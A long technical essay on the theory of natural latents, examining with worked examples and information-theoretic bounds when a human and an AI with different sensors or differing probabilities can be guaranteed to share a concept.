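This combination of two bits is called exclusive-or in logic, but the same failure occurs whenever a concept depends on two quantities that the AI considers independent. Suppose a bridge has two lanes, each carrying 0, 10 or 20 tonnes with equal probability, and is overloaded at 30 tonnes or more. People on both banks can see how far it sags. The AI has a scale under each lane. The bridge is overloaded a third of the time, so whether it is overloaded has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Reading one scale reduces this to 0.61 bits on average, while the AI's empty latent leaves all 0.92 bits.

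In both examples, the AI's data still contain the answer. Someone who knows how the switches work can ask the AI for both positions and work out whether the light is on. The concept is missing only from the latent, the AI's internal summary of its data. This matters to a person who inspects the latent instead of the raw data, or who can't get the raw data because the AI has discarded them.

Adding a sensor can restore the concept. Suppose the AI also has a meter that shows whether the light is drawing power. The two switches together reveal whether the light is on, and so does the meter. Any latent that makes all three readings independent of one another must also make the pair of switches independent of the meter, so it must determine whether the light is on. The empty latent no longer meets this condition, even though any two of the three readings are still independent.

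Observations at different times can serve the same purpose. If people leave the switches alone for a minute, the AI can treat both switches at noon as one part and both switches a minute later as the other. Each part reveals the state of the light. An AI that explains why the switches are in the same positions as before must have a latent that determines the positions of both switches, and therefore the light. This doesn't help if somebody resets the switches at random every minute.

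The size of the parts matters for the same reason. You can't tell from a single atom whether an animal is a dog or a cat, so the concept "dog" isn't redundant over atoms, but you can tell from either the front or the back half of the animal. For some concepts, no half is enough. For example, a machine might have several modes of operation that you can tell apart only by looking at all its components together, because each component can be in the same position in different modes. The human can then treat the whole machine at two different moments as the two parts, provided the mode lasts that long.

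### Sensors with nothing in common

Now suppose the human and the AI have no sensors in common. At a laboratory, the human learns about radiation leaks from water samples and a badge that darkens when exposed to radiation. The AI has a radiation counter and a corridor camera. To keep the numbers simple, assume the probability of a leak is one half.

The counter responds to a leak, but the camera doesn't. As in the theorem's converse, the AI could use the camera footage as its latent. The footage contains no information about leaks, so the human's uncertainty stays at 1 bit. The same can happen with any two parts when only one carries the concept.

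A real AI probably won't keep all its footage, but storing less would not help. Wentworth and Lorell expect a system to represent natural latents if it predicts some observations from others and has limited capacity at some step, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the observations are connected. That summary leaves out any quantity that affects only one sensor, so an efficient AI may treat the counter's extra clicks as noise.

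The human could guarantee that the AI's latent includes the leak by installing a second instrument that responds to leaks. It needn't be the same kind as the first or resemble anything the human uses. A detector on the drains would work, because any latent that explains why the detector and the counter tend to react together must determine whether there is a leak.

### A concept that one instrument records

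As with the thermometer read twice an hour apart, one instrument can supply both parts if the condition lasts. Suppose the counter averages 20 clicks a minute when there is no leak and 40 when there is one. From one minute of clicks, the human can tell correctly whether there is a leak about 97 percent of the time. From ten minutes, the human would be wrong less than once in a million times. If a leak lasts at least 20 minutes, the human can treat the first ten minutes as one part and the next ten as the other, and both redundancy errors are practically zero.

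The two parts will also share features of the instrument. If the counter always clicks 5 percent too often, any latent that explains both ten-minute records must account for that error. The guarantee still holds, but these features may make the concept harder to find, as the ultraviolet marks do.

A two-second burst of radiation, by contrast, affects one short stretch of one instrument's record and nothing else the AI observes. The data can't be divided into two parts that both show the burst, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI's latent will contain it. If the burst leaves a trace, such as a contaminated air filter that the AI tests the next day, data from that trace can serve as the second part.

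This gives a fairly simple test for concepts that depend on a single instrument, like the species of a pine that only a DNA reading reveals. The concept passes if the AI takes a second reading from the same tree, but not if it takes only one and nothing else it observes about the tree depends on the species.

### Temperature and molecules

Temperature, the theory's standard example, shows that the answer depends on what the finer sensors record. Suppose first that the AI measures the energy of every molecule in a gas, while the human has only a thermometer in each of two chunks of it. Falcioni, Villamaina and colleagues (2011) explain in *Estimate of temperature and its uncertainty in small systems* that the total energy of a sample contains all the information the sample holds about its temperature. The AI can therefore still estimate the temperature from its measurements, but knowing how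 the energy is spread among the molecules doesn't improve the estimate.

How well one chunk reveals the temperature depends on how many molecules it contains. For an ideal gas with N molecules and total energy E, Zhang, Fei and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Temperature in Finite-sized System*, give the best unbiased estimate and its standard error:

T̂ = 2E / (3Nk), with a standard error of T √(2 / 3N)

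Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The table applies the formula to helium at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and normal pressure.

| Atoms in the chunk | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 245 K |
| 100 | 24 K |
| 1 million | 0.24 K |
| 24 million (a cubic micrometre) | 0.05 K |
| 24 quadrillion (a cubic millimetre) | 0.0000016 K |

An AI that treats each atom as a separate part has almost no redundancy, because one atom gives almost no information about the temperature. The human can still group the atoms into chunks. Suppose the concept is the temperature to the nearest degree, with 64 equally likely values, so the initial uncertainty is 6 bits. Observing a cubic micrometre leaves about 0.13 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from temperatures close to the boundary between two values. With two such chunks, any perfect AI mediator leaves at most 0.26 bits. With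 two chunks of a cubic millimetre each, the limit is less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

The result is different if the AI records only the positions of the molecules at one instant. In an ideal gas, a molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box at any temperature. If the size of the box and the number of molecules are fixed, a snapshot of positions therefore contains no information about temperature, however precise it is, and no latent can recover the concept from it. A second snapshot a moment later would solve the problem, because the distance each molecule has moved gives its speed.

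When particles exert forces on each other, or something holds them in place, a single snapshot can be enough. Physicists define a "configurational temperature" that *Temperature and its control in molecular dynamics simulations* (2020) describes as depending only on the particles' coordinates and not on their momenta. In its most common form,

kT = (average squared force on a particle) / (average curvature of its potential energy)

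For a particle on a spring of stiffness κ, the force at a distance x from the resting point is κx and the curvature is κ, so kT is κ times the average of x², and hotter particles move further from rest on average. If 1,000 particles sit on separate springs of known stiffness, one snapshot of their positions gives the temperature to within 2.6 percent, or about 8 degrees at 300 kelvin. Measuring all their speeds once gives exactly the same precision.

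*Configurational temperature in dusty plasmas* (2020) recommends this method for experiments on charged dust in which accurate speeds are hard to obtain. *Configurational temperatures and interactions in charge-stabilized colloid* reports that in suspensions of tiny particles in a liquid, positions are easy to measure but momenta are not. An AI that sees only snapshots of particle positions could share the concept of temperature with a human who only reads a thermometer. Any latent that explains why two separate groups of particles both wander unusually far must reflect the temperature, whatever the AI uses that latent for.

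Falcioni and colleagues also describe a model thermometer that shows how different sensors affect precision. A box holds N particles under a piston of mass m, and a constant force F pushes the piston down. Either the piston's average height or its average squared speed gives the temperature, because kT = F × (average height) / (N + 1) and kT = m × (average squared speed). They treat the choice as a matter of convenience.

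Suppose the human records only heights and the AI only speeds. With 30 particles and 10,000 independent readings each, the human knows the temperature to within 0.18 percent, about half a degree at 300 kelvin. The AI's readings give it to within 1.4 percent. The human has to split the AI's record in half to get two parts, and each half gives the temperature only to within 2 percent, or 6 degrees. The AI's latent is therefore sure to distinguish a cold piston from a hot one, but it may not preserve a one-degree difference, which the human can easily detect. As Falcioni and colleagues stress, the readings also have to be far enough apart in time to be independent. Taking them faster would lengthen the record without adding much information.

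### What a human can check without the AI's data

A human can't tell from their own observations alone whether a concept survives. In the staircase example, the human sees a light that is on half the time and looks the same from both ends. If the AI has two cameras pointed at the light, its latent must contain the concept, but if it has a sensor on each switch, its latent might not. The human's observations are the same in both cases, so looking at the light more times won't help them tell which sensors the AI has.

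A list of the AI's sensors and their positions can show whether the AI's data determine what the human sees. If each of the AI's cameras records every colour the human can see, at a higher resolution and from the same position, then the human's view can be computed from the AI's by discarding detail. A wiring diagram shows whether two human readings depend on separate sensors or on the same ones. The human can check both without looking at any recordings.

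If a sensor has nothing in common with human senses, the human can test an instrument of the same model. Suppose a leak detector gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is a leak. If leaks are present half the time, the original uncertainty is 1 bit and the detector leaves 0.08 bits, or 8 percent. If the AI thinks that leaks occur in only 1 case out of 100, the original uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the detector leaves 0.02, or 26 percent. So a laboratory test measures the detector's error rate, but the redundancy error also depends on how common the AI thinks leaks are.

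The mediation error is harder to check because it depends on the AI's internal numbers as well as its data. A human with access to those numbers can use human readings instead of the AI's data. The theorem's bound then holds with the human's observables X₁ and X₂ in place of Y₁ and Y₂, and with the frequencies in the human's records as the probabilities. The human records both readings on many occasions, along with the AI's internal numbers at the time, and tests whether one reading still helps to predict the other once the numbers are known. On the staircase, the AI's empty latent would fail this test, because the view from the top would still predict the view from the bottom perfectly.

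With these records the human could also test directly whether the AI's numbers predict the concept, without using the theorem. But the indirect test covers every concept that both readings reveal, including ones the human hasn't thought of or named. If the AI has hundreds of internal numbers, the same combination may never occur twice, so the indirect test needs a great many records and the human has to assume something about how the numbers relate to the readings. The human also can't run it for a concept like the genome in 1800, when people had no readings of it to record.

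## How much disagreement about probabilities can the theorem bear?

Even when Alice and Bob have the same observables, the uniqueness theorem requires them to assign identical probabilities to those observables. An AI that people build to forecast better than they do won't meet this condition.

One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper hoped that approximate agreement about probabilities would be enough for the theorem to hold. The reader started from the fact that mediation is a condition on each agent's own model, so Bob's latent only has to make the observables independent according to Bob, whether or not they are independent in reality. If approximate agreement were enough, an AI that forecast tides only slightly better than people do would need tide latents that determine the human ones, however strange the rest of its model was.

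### A channel that copies or scrambles

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* rules this out with a counterexample about a communication channel. The input X₁ is a string of a million random bits, and the output X₂ is a string of the same length. The output is a copy of the input if the channel works and fresh random noise if it is broken. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and gives "broken" a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and gives "works" the same tiny probability. Call this probability δ, and let N be the number of bits in each string, one million.

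To find the KL divergence, suppose first that the output matches the input. Alice gave this a probability of nearly 1. Bob gave it about δ, since a broken channel would almost never produce a match by luck. Alice's probability is 2⁵⁰ times Bob's, which makes 50 bits of evidence for her distribution. If the output doesn't match, there are 50 bits of evidence for Bob's. Weighting the two cases by Alice's probabilities gives

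D(P ‖ Q) ≈ (1 − δ) × 50 − δ × 50 ≈ 50 bits

where P is Alice's distribution and Q is Bob's. The divergence in the other direction is the same.

Each agent has a latent that is very nearly natural. Alice's is the input, which mediates perfectly. X₁ determines it, and so does X₂ unless the channel is broken, in which case X₂ gives none of the input's million bits. The larger redundancy error is therefore about δN, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Bob's latent is empty, so either observable determines it and it has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the information that Bob expects the input and output to share, again about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits.

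If Alice and Bob had the same probabilities, the theorem would let her compute her latent from his with at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits of uncertainty. In fact his latent is empty, so all million bits remain uncertain. Restating the theorem inside the AI's model doesn't help, because under Bob's probabilities the output leaves nearly a million bits of uncertainty about the input.

The errors, the KL divergence and the gap between the latents can differ far more in size. With an N-bit channel and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N / 2ᴹ bits, the divergence is about M bits and the gap is N bits. For M = 100 and N = 2⁸⁰, the errors are about a millionth of a bit and the divergence is about 100 bits, but the gap is more than 10²⁴ bits. Therefore, a useful limit on the gap cannot depend only on the errors and the divergence.

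Fifty bits seems small because the data are so large. A standard way to score a forecast is to count the bits needed to record what happened, using short codes for outcomes the forecaster considers likely. If the channel works, Alice needs 1,000,000 bits to record the input and output together, and Bob needs 1,000,050. Bob's score is only 0.005 percent worse than Alice's, yet he lacks her concept entirely.

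### Should these two agents share a concept?

Several readers of the counterexample thought that Alice and Bob ought to have different concepts, because they believe very different things about the channel. One compared the situation to a neuroscience experiment that settles which of two theories correctly explains the activity of neurons. The result takes only a few bits to state, but researchers who learn of it may reorganise their whole picture of the brain. The same reader doubted that the number of bits has much to do with how far a mind should change. A researcher might change their mind after replicating the experiment and studying the raw data, or after reading only the abstract and the authors' names.

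Another measure, total variation distance, shows that the two agents are far apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Alice gives a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ to the event that the output matches the input, and Bob gives it 2⁻⁵⁰. The distance is therefore 1 − 2⁻⁴⁹, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ below the maximum of 1. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also describes the two distributions as intuitively very different, and suggests that a "small" KL divergence may be the wrong test of closeness.

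A reader concerned with alignment was less willing to dismiss the problem. People would like to specify a concept by naming the observables it concerns, because both agents can point to observables in the world, while an agent's probabilities are internal and may be too complicated to work with. The counterexample shows that naming the observables is not enough. The first reader answered that ordinary differences in training data, such as those between the text a language model learns from and a person's experience, may be nothing like the difference between Alice and Bob.

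The first reader also suspected that a realistic agent wouldn't blend the two hypotheses into one set of concepts. People with two incompatible theories usually keep separate concepts for each and try to find out which is right. In the channel example, such an agent could use a latent G that equals the message if the output matches the input, and the word "scrambled" if it doesn't. G is nearly natural for both Alice and Bob, because each can infer its value from the input or the output alone unless they are wrong about whether the channel works. Each gives that a 1-in-10¹⁵ chance, so each redundancy error is only the entropy of that chance, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits. Alice and Bob then have the same concept and disagree only about its likely value.

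The theorem doesn't force Bob to use G, however. His empty latent's error is about 10,000 times G's, but still less than a billionth of a bit. A tolerance of 10⁻¹² bits would rule out the empty latent, but nobody could measure errors that small in a real AI.

### A limit for small disagreements

The size of the concept matters because a redundancy error is an average that combines how often a reading fails with how much is lost when it does. Fano's inequality separates the two.

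Let R be a concept with 2ᴺ possible values, so that it takes at most N bits to state. One person reads it from X₁ as f₁(X₁), and another reads it from X₂ as f₂(X₂). Take the first reading as the true value, and suppose the two readings differ with probability d. Someone who has seen only X₂ can find R in two steps:

1. They learn whether the readings differ. This takes at most h(d) bits, where h(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂ (1 − d) is the binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability d.
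2. They learn R itself. If the readings match, they already have it. If the readings differ, they need at most N more bits.

The second step takes at most dN bits on average, so

H(R | X₂) ≤ h(d) + dN

For a million-bit concept, the possible loss is about 10⁻⁹ bits when d = 2⁻⁵⁰, which is Alice's error in the channel example. When d = 0.01, as with a reading that fails one time in a hundred, the possible loss is about 10,000 bits. That is only 1 percent of the concept, but it is large in absolute terms.

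The inequality also shows how much disagreement the theorem can bear. Let t be the total variation distance between Alice's and Bob's distributions. If Alice thinks the readings differ with probability d, Bob can't put that probability higher than d + t. As long as d + t is at most one half, his own latent M must satisfy

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + h(d + t) + (d + t) N

with the uncertainty and the mediation error both calculated from his probabilities. This is an inference from the theorem and not a published result. It holds for any latent Bob might use.

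Forecasters compare predictions by KL divergence more often than by total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation t is at most √(0.35 D), where D is the KL divergence in bits. The table assumes that Alice expects the two readings to always match and that Bob's latent mediates perfectly.

| KL divergence | Total variation, at most | Uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept, at most | Uncertainty about a million-bit concept, at most |
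|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 bits | 0.6% | 0.06 bits | 5,900 bits |
| 0.001 bits | 1.9% | 0.15 bits | 19,000 bits |
| 0.01 bits | 5.9% | 0.38 bits | 59,000 bits |
| 0.1 bits | 19% | 0.88 bits | 190,000 bits |

The hope about tides is justified for simple concepts if the AI's forecasts are within about a thousandth of a bit of ours. If they differ by 50 bits, Pinsker's inequality no longer restricts the total variation, so there is no guarantee.

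The figures for rich concepts would still be large with tighter inequalities. Suppose Bob gives "broken" a probability of 1 percent, while Alice still gives it 2⁻⁵⁰. Their distributions are 0.01 bits apart in one direction and 0.42 in the other. Bob could use the output X₂ as his latent. It mediates perfectly, and by his own probabilities it would leave about 10,000 bits of uncertainty about the input.

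The limit also applies only to current forecasts. In the earlier example of the two probes, the human and the AI differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point about the chance that both would read zero. After one signal from another sensor, they would have differed by 41 points.

In the earlier example of a shared bit, 1 percent noise left Alice and Bob with nothing they could both know for certain. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a June 2026 post in the series on Gaussian latents, describes this as essentially the tiny-mixtures problem, but the resemblance seems limited. By Fano's inequality, the redundancy error of the noisy bit is at most 0.05 bits, so Alice and Bob still share an approximate version of the concept that is almost unchanged, whereas in the tiny mixture a million bits are lost even though the average error is negligible.

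### Latents built by resampling

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposes several ways to repair the theory, including requiring agents to use a particular natural latent that changes less when the probabilities change. The candidate comes from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which describes how to compute a latent from the predictive distribution alone. To compute it, the agent simultaneously replaces every observable with a fresh draw from that observable's distribution given the others.

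Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same die. To redraw the first batch, the agent works out which biases are plausible given the other 1,000 rolls, picks one at random and generates 500 new rolls. It does the same for the other two batches, and the 1,500 new rolls together are the latent. The new rolls still reflect the die's bias, because all the original batches did, but not the chance variation particular to each batch.

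With three or more observables, the errors of the best available latent limit those of the resampled latent. If any latent has a mediation error of ε_med and a redundancy error of ε_red (in the stochastic sense), the resampled latent has errors of at most 9 ε_med + 7 ε_red. The proof doesn't cover two observables. In a test with 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, the resampled latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, compared with 2.139 for the quantity itself.

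In the channel example, Alice's resampled latent consists of two copies of the message, each with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being noise instead. Bob's consists of two strings of noise, each with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being the message. An addition to the tiny-mixtures post limits how different such latents can be. If x′ is the resampled value, n is the number of observables and the average is over Alice's probabilities for x, then

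average of D(P(x′ | x) ‖ Q(x′ | x)) ≤ n D(P ‖ Q)

Each observable gets its own independent redraw, so the divergence on the left is a sum of n terms. Each term is the divergence between the two agents' forecasts of one observable given the rest. By the chain rule for KL divergence, no term can exceed the divergence between their forecasts of all the observables together.

For the channel, the limit is 2 × 50 = 100 bits, and the actual divergence is also about 100 bits. This is much less than a million bits, but Bob's procedure would still produce the value Alice expects only about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. His latent is almost certain to be noise, so she can't read the message from it.

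Wentworth and Lorell call the bound "mediocre" because it includes a factor of n, the number of observables. With 1,000 observables and a divergence of 0.01 bits, it allows a difference of 10 bits. They suggest applying it to only a few variables at a time and expect that someone could improve it, since the proof adds unnecessary terms. A more basic weakness is that the bound covers only agents that build their latents in this way, whereas the original theorem covers every mediator Bob might use. According to a comment on the resampling post, the method is also mainly useful for ruling out better latents. To find a concept in a network, a researcher would more likely take an internal signal and test whether it meets the conditions.

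A deterministic latent can't behave like Bob's resampled latent either, because Bob's is the message once in 2⁵⁰ times and noise otherwise, which takes an independent coin flip. A comment on *Redux*, the 2026 proof connecting stochastic and deterministic latents, explains that a stochastic latent can use such a coin to switch between two rules, while a deterministic one can't. Distributions close to a tiny mixture were also a difficult case for that proof. In July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* listed them as the remaining hard case, which methods for Gaussian variables couldn't handle. *Redux*, published the following month, covers them too, but it concerns a single distribution and so doesn't apply to two agents who disagree about probabilities.

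Another possible repair is to replace the KL divergence with a different measure. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved that the resampling step Harwood and Gillen found faulty does hold for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds 1 bit. Alice and Bob are almost exactly 1 bit apart by this measure, so nobody using it would expect their concepts to match.

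Changing the measure has drawbacks, however. Wentworth and Lorell's proofs rely heavily on the fact that KL divergences add up across independent variables. Wentworth and Lorell also want to combine the theory with methods from thermodynamics, and KL divergence suits those methods well.

### Latents that stay natural when the weights change

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) grew out of a question about adjectives, namely what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Its theorem concerns several distributions over the same observables, a weighted average of them, and a latent defined by the same P(λ | x) for all of them. If the latent is approximately natural over the average, and small changes in the weights leave its errors unchanged to a first approximation, then it is also approximately natural over each distribution.

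The redundancy part needs no condition on the weights. The error under the average is at least the weighted average of the separate errors, so

error under one distribution ≤ error under the average ÷ weight of that distribution

The limit on the mediation error does depend on the condition about changing weights.

Alice's distribution is an average over the two hypotheses, with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ on "broken". If the channel is broken, the output leaves a million bits of the input unknown. Her redundancy error is only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits because that million is multiplied by the weight. If the weight rises to 1 percent, her error rises to 10,000 bits. Bob's empty latent fails in the same way when "works" gains weight. But the latent G, which is either the message or "scrambled", has a redundancy error of at most 1 bit for any weights, because its error is the entropy of the choice between the two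 hypotheses.

A reader illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages several models of closing share prices. The firm believes that certain "market factors" explain why the prices move together, and that it could estimate them equally well from either half of the shares in an index. If this remains true when the firm changes the models' weights, every model in the average must reflect the market factors. But if one model just produces random prices, the market factors explain less and less as that model gains weight, so the firm can detect it by changing the weights. The post's authors confirmed this interpretation.

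For a human and an AI, the distributions could be their two forecasts. A latent that stays natural over every mixture of the forecasts is a redund in both models, so the human's latent and the AI's latent each determine it. The forecasts can differ greatly, but someone must have both to run the test. The guarantee can also be nearly trivial for one side, as it is for Bob, who is so sure G will be "scrambled" that even an empty latent predicts G almost perfectly.

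The tiny-mixtures post also suggests judging both agents' latents by the true distribution. If the channel really works, Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mistake. If each agent's probabilities are within 1 percentage point of the truth in total variation, the two agents' probabilities are within 2 points of each other, and the Fano limit applies. The hope about tides was attractive partly because the AI only had to believe that its latent mediates. With this repair, the latent must actually mediate, and neither agent can observe the whole true distribution to check.

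### Concepts as parts of short programs

Wentworth and Lorell's best answer so far does without probabilities in its conditions. It treats the observables as fixed strings of bits, such as digital photographs, and a latent as part of a short program that prints them. Each description has a shared part, Λ, and a private part for each string, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. A fixed machine prints the string xᵢ when someone gives it Λ and φᵢ. The two conditions become:

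- **Mediation:** Λ and all the private parts together are within ε bits of the shortest description that prints every string.
- **Redundancy:** for each string taken alone, Λ′ and a private part are within ε′ bits of the shortest description that prints it.

If Λ meets the first condition and Λ′ meets the second, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here K(Λ′ | Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints all the data, and O means "up to a constant factor". The logarithm is there mainly because programs sometimes have to include the lengths of the strings they handle.

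Suppose two files begin with the same 400,000 random bits, and each continues with 600,000 random bits of its own. The shared block meets both conditions. If Λ left out part of it, both private parts would have to store the missing piece, and the total would be longer than necessary. If Λ′ were the whole first file, it would add 600,000 useless bits to any description of the second. Mediators and redunds therefore behave as they do in the version with probabilities.

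Now suppose Alice and Bob see one actual input and output from the channel, and the two match. In this version, a prior belief affects only the length of the code. Because Bob thought a working channel so unlikely, his shortest description is 50 bits longer than Alice's, or about 1,000,050 bits instead of 1,000,000. With an empty latent, he would have to store the message twice, which takes 2,000,000 bits, so his latent must contain the message. The error is on the order of 50 bits for the difference in priors plus 20 for the logarithm. Wentworth and Lorell claim that, in general, the divergence between two agents' priors, in bits, is just added to the error terms.

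Seventy bits is negligible for a million-bit message but far too much for a yes-or-no concept, which takes only one bit to state. The logarithm alone is about 20 bits for a million bits of data, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. So this version tolerates beliefs as different as Alice's and Bob's, but only for concepts that take many bits to state. The Fano limit can cover a one-bit concept, but it requires the beliefs to be close.

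Agents may also use different machines, which is like writing their programs in different languages. The error then includes the length of an interpreter that simulates one machine on the other. A 10-kilobyte interpreter is 80,000 bits long, which would exceed the size of many concepts.

The ideal learner behind this version is a Solomonoff inductor, whose starting probabilities favour short programs. Critics object that these probabilities depend on the choice of machine, and defenders answer that different versions converge as data accumulate. Because no computer can calculate the probabilities, defenders also use approximations that a computer can calculate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two defences conflict, because the computable approximations don't always converge. Any real AI has to be computable, so it may not reach the agreement that the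 ideal learners would.

### Ordering a drink

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the program version with two Solomonoff inductors in a bar. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, the customer says yes, and the right drink arrives, even though the customer has given hardly any information about which drinks count as the same kind. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, someone who wanted a blue drink might get a pink one of the same strength.

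In the simplest case, the bar serves only vodka. Both inductors observe the same shots and find a natural latent over them. By the theorem, a short program can convert one latent into the other. When the bartender pours a new shot, both models treat it as having what all the shots have in common, plus some details of its own, so it is the kind of thing the customer expected.

When there are several kinds of drink, the inductors first have to sort them into groups. Suppose there are eight drinks. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 another, and drinks 6 and 8 a third, and drinks in different groups share no information. Only one sorting then fits, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information. If the customer points at drink 7, the bartender looks up the latent for its group and uses it to make another drink.

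Real drinks of different kinds have much in common, such as glass and liquid. Wentworth and Lorell answer that both inductors can take their background knowledge as given and look only for what the drinks share beyond it. Each should use only knowledge that it expects the other to have too. A reviewer found the argument fairly compelling but thought this step needed more justification. The reviewer also expected real categories to depend partly on what an agent cares about, which the theory leaves out, and wanted a rigorous example of a natural latent of this kind. Such an example might come from running a single complicated program on many random inputs and using the outputs as the strings.

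### The same data points

Wentworth and Lorell offered the program version as a way around small disagreements, but a reader of their 2025 paper questioned whether it was one, since both agents still observe the same data points. The agents can have different background knowledge, which requires extra bits, but the strings x₁ to xₙ are the same for both. Wentworth and Lorell had already acknowledged a similar limitation in their bar example, where they assume that both inductors observe every drink and call this "our most egregious simplification of the problem".

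The objection is correct, and it limits how useful the program version is for a human and an AI with different sensors. Suppose the customer and the bartender photograph the drinks from opposite ends of the bar, and each photograph contains 500,000 bits of detail that the other lacks. Adding that detail to the error terms, as one would for a difference in priors, would make them far larger than any concept of a drink.

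The theorem can still help if every photograph, from either end, contains the information that makes up the concept. The redundancy condition applies to each photograph separately, so a concept that is a redund over all the photographs is also a redund over each person's photographs alone. The customer's and bartender's latents each mediate between that person's photographs, so each latent determines the concept. Each latent may also contain features shared only within that person's set, such as a scratch on the customer's lens. Neither inductor can identify those features from its own photographs alone.

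## Can more data or conversation bring two observers to agree?

If small disagreements about probabilities can ruin a translation, two agents might try to remove them by watching the same events for longer or by telling each other what they expect. Statisticians and economists have proved theorems about both methods, mostly without latents in mind. These theorems show when two agents can reach the agreement on observables that the uniqueness theorem assumes.

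### Watching the same events

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about shared data in 1962. Two agents, P and Q, observe the same endless stream of data, and each starts with their own probabilities for everything it might contain. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between their forecasts of all later observations after they have seen the first n. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

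If P assigns positive probability to every event that Q does, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under Q. If Q also assigns positive probability to every event that P does, both agents are certain that their forecasts will merge. The Fano limit on translation errors uses the same distance, so this is the right kind of agreement for the uniqueness theorem.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives a proof based on the ratio

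Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

This ratio measures how much better Q has predicted the data so far than P has. Under Blackwell and Dubins's condition, it settles at a positive number. If P and Q still gave noticeably different forecasts, new data would keep moving the ratio, so their forecasts must be close once it has settled.

The lecture follows a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads one time in nine and an optimist who expects eight in nine. The coin actually lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only 1.1 percentage points, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23. It falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so it takes about 340,000 flips to reach 0.01. (For a coin with one fixed bias, the convergence comes from a related result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.)

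The uniqueness theorem requires agreement about only two observables, which is easier to reach than agreement about the whole future. But if each observable is a batch of 500 flips, a normal approximation gives a distance of about 0.18 after the first 600 flips. Larger batches make the coin's bias closer to a natural latent, but they also magnify any remaining disagreement.

Merging can resolve even the disagreement about whether the channel copies or scrambles a million-bit message. Suppose the channel always does one or the other, and Alice and Bob both see the first 100 bits of an input and its output. If all 100 match, Bob's odds that the channel works rise from about 1:2⁵⁰ to about 2⁵⁰:1, which removes the disagreement that hid the million-bit concept.

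The agents' forecasts never merge if they rule out each other's possibilities. In QuantEcon's example, one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, and another is certain that it does so 75 percent of the time. Neither learns anything from the flips, so their forecasts for the next one stay 45 percentage points apart. The problem can also be one-sided. Suppose the human assumes that heads comes up less than half the time, while the AI allows any frequency. Their forecasts merge if the coin favours tails, but if it favours heads, only the AI learns that it does.

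*Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a betting version of the theorem. Unless the two forecasters' predictions converge in total variation, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against their forecasts.

Data can also widen the gap between agents' probabilities before narrowing it, as a single signal did for the AI and the human who predicted the two probes. One reader in the spreadsheet discussion expected the final gap to be no larger than the initial one, which is true of the ratio between agents' odds if they agree on what the signal means. The AI's odds were ten times the human's both before and after the signal.

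The most restrictive requirement for a human and an AI is that both observe the same stream of data. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random each day, and only the AI sees the switch that sets the colour. Every morning, the human gives red a probability of 50 percent, while the AI gives it 0 or 100. Even if they started with identical probabilities, they will differ by 50 percentage points every day, however long they both watch the lamp.

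### The same signals, read differently

Agents who see the same data and agree about future data may still disagree about the hidden cause. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied two people who see the same signals but are slightly unsure how the signals depend on a hidden state.

Their main example can be applied to a leak detector. Alice is 99.9 percent sure that the detector beeps on about 70 percent of days if there is a leak and about 30 percent if there isn't, give or take half a percentage point. Bob is equally sure of 72 and 28 percent. Each assigns the remaining 0.1 percent to the possibility that the beeps have nothing to do with leaks and could come at any rate. Alice initially thinks the probability of a leak is one third, and Bob thinks it is two thirds.

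After many years, the detector has beeped on 70 percent of days. Alice considers that rate about 100,000 times more likely with a leak than without one, so her odds on a leak rise to about 50,000 to 1. The rate lies outside both of Bob's ranges, so he concludes that the beeps mean nothing and keeps his probability of a leak at two thirds. If the rate had been 72 percent, Bob would have been sure of the leak and Alice would have stayed at one third. At any long-run rate, their probabilities end up at least a third apart.

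Both nevertheless put the probability of a beep tomorrow at 70 percent. They agree on observables, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies, and the beep rate is close to a natural latent over two long stretches of the record. The theorem therefore guarantees that they share the concept of the beep rate, but they may still draw different conclusions from it about the leak, which is usually what they want to know about.

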